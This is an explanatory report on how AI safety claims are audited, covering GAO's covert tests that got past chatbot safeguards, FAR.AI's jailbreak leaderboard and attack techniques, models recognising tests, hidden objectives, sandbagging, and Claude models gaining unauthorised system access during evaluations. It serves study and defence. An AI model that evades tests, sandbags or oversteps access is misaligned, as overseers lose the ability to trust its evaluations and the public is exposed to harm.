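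- **Restricted:** nobody outside can examine the material, even in confidence. The authors must explain why and narrow the claim.

Authors may mention a restricted claim as background but may not use it to argue that a model falls below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that the evidence supports a release. For example, if a developer reports that 90 days of monitoring suggested no escalation of incidents, and no outsider can check this, a paper may include the claim only as context.

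The rule stops a developer from citing evidence that nobody else may examine as a reason for others to accept a release. This may seem harsh when the secret evidence is excellent, but the rule doesn't treat the developer's claim as false or forbid the release. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that a company's inability to share evidence even with a confidential panel is itself information about the claim.

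The panel would consist of five to seven academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, none affiliated with the companies. Members would serve fixed three-year terms and withdraw from any case involving someone they had worked with in the past five years. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that few reviewers are qualified and that some have ties to the companies, and the five-year rule would leave even fewer for a given case. They suggest starting with at most five papers a year, far too few to cover every important system card.

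Partial disclosure is already common. Anthropic has committed to giving outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports, and the evaluation group METR reviewed part of one in 2026. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the most cooperative case they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and UK AISI ran its own evaluation. But Anthropic redacted important sections of the risk report, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

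### Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office

Outsiders can also test a product without the developer's help. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) notes that the developers didn't know about the tests.

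GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, describes the results. Investigators asked two of the chatbots for help with a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four platforms responded at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators used common techniques to get round these safeguards and obtained feasible information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

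*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on GAO's work, reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI and allowed up to 24 working hours per platform. They began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised in response to each chatbot's answers and succeeded on all four using common techniques. A static test of the prewritten prompts would therefore have found no failures.

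GAO checked the chatbots' information through research, surveillance and expert interviews, without building a device or attacking anything. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that some answers contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps, and that the investigators didn't test every instruction. GAO still judged the plans "largely viable".

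The claim that a patient user could get such help from the spring versions is therefore measured under held-out adaptive attack, by a tester independent of all four companies. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support comparisons between platforms.

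GAO has weaker support for the statement in its summary that the platforms produced plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". When Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, GAO replied that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. The comparison is argued and not measured, because no group of people did the same task with a search engine.

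OpenAI's reply shows how much the result depends on what counts as a successful attack. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (about 0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO counted the whole exercise as a failure of the safeguards. Both can be right, because answers that each look acceptable may add up to a plan. OpenAI also questioned how much of the plan came from ChatGPT, and MeriTalk confirms that the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience. Outsiders would need the transcripts to determine how much ChatGPT contributed.

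OpenAI then replayed the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. This is weak evidence of better protection, because OpenAI ran the test itself and the requests were fixed replies to an older model's answers. Jain and colleagues found that replayed attacks seldom work against a different model, so we would expect more refusals even if a new attacker could beat GPT-6 Astra as easily as the older model.

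GAO's tests don't fit any AAL, because even AAL-1 requires some non-public information. The investigators couldn't switch off a safeguard or find out which one had failed. But they tested the product that customers use, and no company could prepare for the tests. An auditor with deep access depends on the developer's cooperation, so a regulator would benefit from using both deep-access audits and tests like GAO's.

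### How audits go wrong

An audit can lead to the wrong conclusion even if everyone involved is honest. For example, the auditor may correctly measure one part of a company and readers may apply the result to the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor may examine a well-protected public chatbot while staff use a less restricted version internally. The company may change a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately may cause harm together. Even good filters on the public product don't prevent harm if someone steals the model and runs it without them.

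The auditor's measurements may also be wrong. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the mistakes they made while checking five safety benchmarks on two small open models. They altered the questions and checked whether scores changed only when they should. The table lists the five kinds of failure they found. Its last column adds a counterpart to each from tests of safeguards, which they did not study.

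| Failure | What happened | Counterpart in a test of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An alteration that has no effect | On two benchmarks, the scoring code ignored one type of alteration every time | The software never delivers the attack, so the success rate is zero |
| Unreadable answers | The software could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | The grader counts answers it can't read as refusals |
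| Unfaithful scoring | A model scored 99% on a test of stereotyping because the software counted the stereotyped sentence as correct | The grader counts harmful answers as safe |
| Broken pairing | The software treated original and altered questions as unrelated when it calculated the margin of error | Testers ignore the fact that they ran the same attacks with and without the safeguard |
| A misread score | A model's answers didn't change with the demographic group in the question, which could mean a fair model or a useless test | Few attacks succeed, which could mean a good safeguard or a system that refuses everything |

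None of these mistakes is visible in the final numbers. The first was hard to find even in the code, because a check on a different part of the software had shown only 0.2% and 1.8% of alterations to be ineffective. While fixing it, the team introduced another mistake, which made one benchmark appear completely insensitive to changes in wording. They noticed only when they looked at the raw probabilities behind the scores.

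An auditor who reruns the developer's evaluation with the developer's code will reproduce mistakes like these. The auditor can catch many of them by writing separate code, reading some raw outputs and including a positive control.

Li and colleagues want every audit used as evidence for regulators to include a log of the mistakes found during the audit. Each entry would give the wrong number, how the team discovered the mistake, how much the correction changed the result, and whether an earlier fix had caused the problem. Keeping the log would take little effort, and it would show readers how closely the auditors had checked their own work. An empty log would usually mean that nobody had looked for mistakes, though it might mean that there were none.

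The study shows that such mistakes happen, but not how often. It covers one team's software, and the evidence on broken pairing comes from an older run with a different model. None of its ten combinations of model and benchmark could have earned the label "confirmatory", because two of the six required checks were still only proposals. The result therefore does not measure the quality of the benchmarks.

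### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The laws in California and New York, and parts of the EU's AI Act, generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

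The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the Act's framework and disclosure requirements. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. According to Levi and colleagues, a developer that fails to arrange an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

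Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source at AAL-3.

The Act doesn't require any particular test of a safeguard. A developer whose framework promised only tests with fixed attacks could run those tests, document them and pass the audit. However, the part of the Act that auditors must check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might have to ask whether a company misled people by calling a model robust based on tests with fixed attacks. The Act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so the prohibition may not cover many such claims.

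GAO's findings would probably fall outside the Act. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not with conventional bombs. It also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, and GAO acknowledges that the information it obtained wasn't new.

The EU's rules come closer to requiring a demanding test. Article 55 of the AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Outsiders need not do the testing. Recital 114 in the Act's preamble, as given on the European Commission's page, allows "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate.

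Running an old list of jailbreaks is adversarial testing, because it tries to make a model fail, but it isn't adaptive. None of these laws appears to expressly require attackers to adapt to the defence or use attacks the developer hasn't seen. A regulator could argue that fixed attacks are no longer state of the art, because many defences have passed them and then failed. Until a regulator or a technical standard adopts that view, a company can meet its legal duties and still have evidence only from known attacks.

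### Secrecy and outside checks

GAO withheld its prompts and didn't reveal which platform gave which answers, because the details could help someone repeat the attacks. That is a good reason to withhold them from the public, but not from the companies. In a letter that Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes, Anthropic asked GAO for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results" and perhaps improve its safeguards. A second team of qualified testers should see the transcripts too. The public currently has to trust GAO's account of much of what happened, and the rule about restricted evidence should apply to claims of danger as well as claims of safety.

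Once attacks are shared, they are no longer held out, even if nothing leaks. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that protect the company's secrets from the auditor and prevent the company from watching the test. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried such a system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Until these systems work for full-size products, testers can hold back some successful attacks for a retest, as Apollo did with Auto Mode.

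Test results may stay secret for political reasons as well as for safety. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the safety group Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the institute never published the finished report, and people familiar with the matter said the institute wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The institute declined to comment.

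People who would be embarrassed by a result therefore shouldn't have the final say on whether it is too dangerous to share. Two arrangements provide a check on them without requiring anyone to publish a dangerous prompt. Under the NeurIPS proposal, the confidential panel can overrule authors who classify material as more sensitive than it is. In Illinois, developers choose their own redactions, but they must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows, and the auditor can see the redacted material.

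## Claims about how a model behaves when it is not being tested

Some important safety claims are about how a model behaves when it is not being tested. For example, a developer may claim that its model has no hidden objectives, meaning aims that the developer didn't intend and that the model doesn't reveal. Such claims are hard to check, even for an auditor who can read the transcript of every test, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

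When testers attack a jailbreak defence, the adversary is a person, but here it may be the model itself. A held-out scenario must therefore also be one that the model can't recognise as a test. Otherwise it is of limited use, even if no developer has seen or trained on it.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Suppose that testers give a model 3,000 chances to deceive a user or disable a safeguard, and it never does either. The argument that this result proves little has four steps:

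1. The claim covers every situation the model will meet, but the testers see only the ones they set up.
2. A model without a hidden objective would behave well in all 3,000.
3. A model that had one, recognised the tests and concealed it would also behave well in all 3,000.
4. Both models would leave the same record, so the record can't show which of them the developer has.

Few models would conceal an objective perfectly, so a clean record is usually some evidence of good behaviour outside tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of the situations it thinks are real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of tests. It then misbehaves in a share (1 − *r*)*p* of the scenarios. If the 3,000 scenarios are independent, the rule of three puts that share below 0.1%, so *p* is below 0.1%/(1 − *r*).

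If the model never recognises a test, it misbehaves in fewer than 0.1% of real situations. If it recognises 90% of tests, the limit rises to 1%, and at 99% to 10%. If it recognises all of them, the result sets no limit, however many scenarios the testers add. Nobody knows the recognition rate *r* precisely enough to say which of these limits applies.

There are signs that *r* is rising. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. He thinks GPT-6 Astra already recognised them often, sometimes without saying so. OpenAI says models are getting better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Newer models may therefore easily recognise a scenario as artificial even if it seemed realistic to earlier ones.

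A model may recognise a test without saying so. In a study that used simulated deployments, Anthropic drew its main examples from transcripts in which the model did not remark that it was being evaluated, but warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of recognition.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being assessed, and compared their behaviour in tests with their behaviour in similar cases from real use. The models respected warnings more often in real use, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. Its experiments suggest that the difference partly depends on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that thinks a scenario is testing its skill might treat a warning as an obstacle to get round.

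Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and the systems were real. If Claude believed the instructions, it may have been less careful because it thought nothing was real.

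A grader therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Tests can still help compare models, since models that scored better on OpenAI's evaluation also tended to do better in real use.

### Which claims behaviour can settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) centre their position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, on the argument from identical records. They argue that regulators increasingly ask for evidence of properties, such as the absence of hidden objectives, that no observation of a model's outputs can verify. The table shows which claims they think behaviour can settle.

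| Claim | Is behavioural evidence sufficient? | Is evidence from inside the model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's bias or robustness is within stated limits | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

The second and third rows differ because a single working exploit shows that a model can write exploits, but a model may have a hidden objective even if it doesn't reveal it in a thousand conversations.

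Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if what testers observed doesn't support what the developer claims. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept behavioural tests for narrower claims with moderate consequences, and object only when a mistake about the claim could be catastrophic.

The first row is reasonable for robustness to a specified kind of attack, but too generous for robustness to any attacker, since many defences have passed one set of attacks and failed another. The table also has no row for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. That claim belongs with the last two rows whenever the model might be sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing worse on a test than it could.

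The four-step argument applies fully only to a model that recognises every test and never slips up. For a less capable model, thousands of clean scenarios make a hidden objective less likely, though they can't verify that there is none.

Seth and Sankarapu also examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and asked whether outside testers have the access they would need to check the required claims. They rated California's SB 53 in the worst of three categories and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act in the middle one. Singapore's AI Verify did best, because it breaks many claims into parts that ordinary tests can check. These ratings depend on a judgement about what each text presumes. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can often comply with documents alone, so it may be within the law even when nobody can verify its claims.

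### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind tried to avoid this problem in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro by arguing that the model is unable to scheme, which would make its intentions matter much less. The argument assumes that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about its own circumstances and being able to use them. Google DeepMind tested Gemini on five stealth tasks and eleven situational awareness tasks, and concluded from the model's poor results that it lacked at least one of these abilities.

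Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on this safety case. To judge how far the results favoured each claim over its opposite, they considered whether the tasks captured the ability in question, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether its failures would carry over to deployment. They gave their verdicts on a five-category verbal scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The table shows these verdicts, as reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

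| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good guide to the ability | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tasks | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The support is weaker in the last row because a model can fail a task for many reasons. The reviewers learned much from only two of the five stealth tasks. One required the model to commit a subversive act and remove the traces, and the other required it to phrase forbidden content so that a classifier would miss it. A third task involved breaking rules over a long period, and a model could fail it by planning badly. The remaining two depended at least as much on persuasion, or on how closely anyone was watching, as on stealth.

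The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven situational awareness tasks. In nine of the tasks, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish its work without changing a configuration file. All eleven measured what the model did, so a model that understood its situation but chose not to act on it would have got the same score as one that didn't understand it.

Most of the tests also covered only the model by itself in a single session. A deployed agent may have tools, a memory that lasts between sessions, and colleagues who paste useful information into its instructions. Any of these could give it an ability that the model lacks on its own.

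Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is a more basic problem. A model good enough at stealth to be dangerous would also be able to fail a stealth test on purpose. The results therefore set only a lower bound on Gemini's abilities, while the safety case requires an upper bound. Google DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation, but the reviewers found no argument in the safety case for ruling it out.

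The reviewers also questioned the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no concealment involved. This example counts against the wording of the safety case's top-level claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It doesn't refute a claim about scheming, since the update was an accident. The reviewers recommended narrowing the top-level claim to harm through scheming.

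They think no amount of black-box testing could give enough assurance for a system this dangerous. They note that when harm could be severe, other industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through tests alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, even if the model never recognised that it was being tested.

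The reviewers applied a demanding standard, judging the document as if it had supported a decision to deploy the model, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had ever used it that way. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias toward finding it safe. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field and praise the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. Still, their objections to inferring the ability from the tasks would hold under a gentler standard, because nine variations on one task are weak evidence about a broad ability.

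### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An inability argument also stops holding once models gain the missing ability. Developers are working to build some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on, because users want agents that understand their circumstances. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much can depend on such an argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. One of its claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, meaning a serious flaw in a model's aims that shows itself across many settings and that Anthropic has missed. The report offers four supports for this claim:

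- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such a flaw unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training processes makes it somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced one.
- The alignment assessment of these models makes it unlikely.

None of the four supports justifies "very unlikely" by itself, so the conclusion depends on their combined weight. That weight is smaller if they share a weakness. For example, if Anthropic's good experience with earlier models came from tests that those models recognised as tests, the first support would have the same weakness as the fourth. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

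Anthropic concluded in its Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the Risk Report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

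Anthropic and METR therefore both concluded that the risk was low, but for partly different reasons. METR's agreement mostly supports the claim that the models couldn't yet do enough damage. A reader who knew only that an outside group agreed might take it as support for the claim that the models are well aligned, so the two claims should be graded separately.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they relied on the company's description of its own evidence. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

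METR (2026) had already raised test recognition in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the report mainly about how well the alignment assessment could detect misalignment, since a model that recognised the assessment could have weakened it.

Limited capabilities seem to support safety claims only temporarily. In 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It rated the risk from its July 2026 models as "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating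 AI research. Developers who argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough have to make the argument again for each stronger model, and at some point the argument will fail.

### Held-out tests of alignment training

Once developers can no longer point to a model's limited capability as evidence that it is safe, they will have to rely more on alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well. Tests that resemble the training can easily make it look more successful than it is.

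*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of alignment training in experiments on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test, but not its results on separate audits. The training had changed how the model behaved in that kind of case, but apparently not much else.

Other training carried over better. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behaved well.

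The same score can therefore get different grades depending on how the model was trained. If the model was trained on similar cases, a low rate of misbehaviour is "measured on known cases", even if no test question appeared word for word in the training data. If it was trained on advice alone, the same rate is much closer to "measured on held-out cases". As with jailbreaks, the developer has to hold out a whole kind of situation, not just individual cases.

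Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the risk of contamination or "Goodharting". Goodharting is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. It can happen without any test case entering the training data. If a developer repeatedly audits a model and adjusts its training until it passes, the developer has fitted the training to the audit. A fair report would name the tests that influenced training and give separate results for tests the developer first ran after training ended.

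A held-out audit can show that a model learned more than the answers to one test, but the model might still recognise the audit as a test. This doubt seems especially strong when the test is made of fictional dilemmas, so the result near zero is better evidence about how well different kinds of training generalise than about what the model would do in real use.

### What could raise the grade

The claim that a model has no hidden objectives should be graded "argued" if the only evidence for it is a clean behavioural record. Such a record shows only that the model gave no sign of hidden objectives in the scenarios tested. The developer still has to argue that the model would behave the same way elsewhere, and can strengthen that argument with several kinds of evidence.

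**Varied audits** make it less likely that the model recognised every test. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has the model under test continue them. For tasks that use tools, a second model simulates the tools' responses from a snapshot of the original files and records. This removes many signs that the conversation is a test, but OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal it. Audits that use the same simulator may also share its flaws, so a model that spotted one flaw could recognise all of those audits as tests.

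Comparing matched cases from tests and real use, as OpenAI did with warnings, is especially useful because it measures how much a model's behaviour differs between the two. Any argument from test results to real use has to assume that this difference is small. The comparison works only for behaviour common enough to appear in real use, so it may miss a well-concealed objective.

Even a large set of records can mislead if people search it badly. Anthropic found three of its four cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious. Anyone making a claim based on such a search should state which records it covered and how it was done.

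**Planted-flaw exercises** test the auditors. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, which serves as a positive control, and ask a team that doesn't know the objective to find it. The exercise should also include models with no planted objective. Otherwise, a team that always reports a suspicion would get a perfect score.

Seth and Sankarapu describe one such exercise in which teams with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, did much better than a team without access to the training data. The teams also differed in what data they could see, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed. A planted objective may be easier to find than one that emerged by accident, because researchers can plant only the kinds of objective they have thought of, and the training used to plant them may leave traces that ordinary training wouldn't.

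Seth and Sankarapu want developers to give outside testers access to internal evidence because it could distinguish between two models that behave identically. They propose three kinds. A linear probe is a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for a pattern associated with, say, deception. Activation patching copies internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes. The third kind is a comparison of a model's internals before and after training.

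In one cited study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic concealment scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. In another, probes on reasoning models showed that an internal signal associated with refusing a request dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model began its answer, and the answer alone would not have revealed this drop.

These probes are less useful for showing that deception is absent. Suppose 100 of a million responses are deceptive. A probe with those error rates would flag up to 99 of them, along with about 10,000 honest responses. If none were deceptive, it would still flag about 10,000, and that number would typically vary by about 100 in either direction by chance. The total would therefore barely distinguish the two cases. People could read the flagged responses, but a good deception may not be visible in the text.

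A probe also learns from examples already labelled as deceptive, so it may miss a kind of deception that wasn't among them. More ambitious methods are meant to break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, but a network can represent more features than it has neurons, which makes many of the features overlap. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which one popular method for separating them, the sparse autoencoder, did worse than simple probes or even random baselines. They conclude that interpretability is necessary for these claims but not yet sufficient.

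Few outsiders could run such checks today, because the checks require access to the model's internals, which auditors would get only at AAL-2 and above. Until more outsiders have that access, the strongest claim a developer could reasonably make would be about a particular search, for example that a team which had found eight of ten planted objectives, using named methods and a stated level of access, found no hidden objectives in this version of the model. That claim could be graded as measured. The broader claim that the model has no hidden objectives would still be graded as argued, although the search would support it much better than a clean record alone.

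## Caveats for claims not tested against adaptive attacks

A developer can test a safeguard against people who adapt their attacks, even though it can rarely rule out hidden objectives. Many developers have published claims without running such a test. These claims are still useful if they include caveats that make clear how far to trust them. The table gives wording for five such caveats. A developer fills in the brackets, and can drop or update a caveat after running the test in the last column.

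| What the caveat limits | Model wording | Test that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | "We tried [number] attacks of [kinds]. The result may not hold for others." | Held-out adaptive attacks, which extend the result to attackers of a stated skill and budget |
| Knowledge | "We have not tested attackers who know how the safeguards work." | Attackers read a full description of the safeguards, then revise their attacks against the frozen version |
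| Level of security | "Real attackers may succeed more often. This is an upper bound on the system's security, not an estimate of it." | Adaptive attacks with a fixed budget, which give an estimate for that budget |
| Ranking | "The order of these systems may change under adaptive attack." | The same adaptive budget, spent separately on each system |
| Version | "This result is for [version and settings], tested on [dates]." | A test of the current version with fresh attacks, which renews the date |

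FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published on 29 July 2026, shows why each caveat is needed. Its testers ran the same fixed attacks on models from four companies.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues built the attacks from 67 techniques. Twenty-three of these can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example by presenting it as role-play or as a missing part of a document. Another 21 add pressure or context, such as a claim to authority. Seventeen disguise the request, and six are scripted follow-up messages. Each attack combines one of the 23 with a selection of the others. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations against each model, plus 500 chosen by one experienced tester.

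The follow-up messages stay the same whatever the model answers, so the attacks are static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each one requires a search against the live model, which is practical for a handful of requests but not for 1,500 attacks on several models. They add that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stall. The omission therefore matters most for the two models that passed.

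| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, chosen by the expert | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Over $14,200 |

The first two costs are FAR.AI's average spending per jailbreak found. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If a universal jailbreak exists, FAR.AI is 95% confident that someone searching in this way would have to spend at least that much to find it. The same figure appears for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the search also found nothing, so it can't be used to compare the strength of models that passed.

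The estimated cost of a jailbreak also depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 at $24. A second estimate, by Timm and colleagues, is $206. It assumes that an attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. It also accounts for many of the jailbreaks being near-copies of one another. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

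Alongside the results, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if its developer has deployed reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds reliably gets dangerous help from it. FAR.AI calls this a floor because publicly described defences already stop such attacks.

### Why each caveat is needed

The 1,500 attacks are a small sample of what an attacker could try. FAR.AI held back some attacks and spread the expert's 500 evenly across the 23 main techniques instead of refining the best ones.

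An attacker who knew the defence would do more than a non-adaptive test does. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, explains in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that adaptive attackers look at whether a separate safeguard or the model itself stopped an attempt, then adjust the next one. They may not need access to their target to develop an attack. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, an attack developed on one set of layered safeguards succeeded 33% of the time against another set, though both were experimental systems, not commercial products.

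The result of a test with fixed attacks is an upper bound on security because an adaptive attacker can try those attacks first, then others if they fail. Such an attacker should do at least as well as the fixed attacks against the same system and by the same rule for success. Many defences that did well on fixed tests have done much worse once attackers adapted.

Gleave says that with enough effort, attackers can still find a universal jailbreak for all of these models, and that the strongest take his team on the order of weeks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at UK AISI had also broken every leading system they tried, but that the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. The hours of expert effort needed to break a model are therefore more informative than a pass or a fail, since they can show progress even when every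 model eventually fails.

Rankings are less certain than they look. The leaderboard doesn't distinguish Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, because both scored zero. In the Cisco study, Conley and Chang found that single-prompt and multi-turn success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of 15 models, with the multi-turn rate higher for some and lower for others. Adaptive attacks could easily change the order of two models with similar scores, but they probably wouldn't make Grok 4.5 look stronger than Claude Fable 5, because the difference between those two is large.

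A ranking may also not carry over to another kind of attack. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did best on Gray Swan's prompt injection test, with success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% for up to 15 attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the second weakest of the four models FAR.AI tested. The Gemini 4 models are newer and faced a different threat, so the comparison doesn't show that adaptation changed the ranking.

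The same tracker covers Grok 4.7, two versions after the one FAR.AI tested, and newer models from the other three companies. A model's safeguards may also change without a new version number, so the date of a test matters. Gleave points out that retraining a separate filter is much cheaper than retraining the main model, and that developers increasingly retrain filters soon after someone finds a jailbreak. Settings matter too. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning levels, and their safeguards may be weaker at lower levels.

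### Why failing a static test is stronger evidence than passing

A single working jailbreak proves that the tested version of a model has a weakness, whatever later tests find, while a pass shows only that the attacks tried didn't find one. If skilled testers eventually break every model, as Davies reports, a pass on a static test should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a universal jailbreak exists. It is better evidence of how much work finding one would take.

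Errors by the automated judge add to this asymmetry. In a human check of 600 responses, the judge had wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successes. At that rate, a useless attack would appear to succeed on about two of the 72 requests in a domain, far below the 54 required for a universal jailbreak. False positives therefore can't explain the results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

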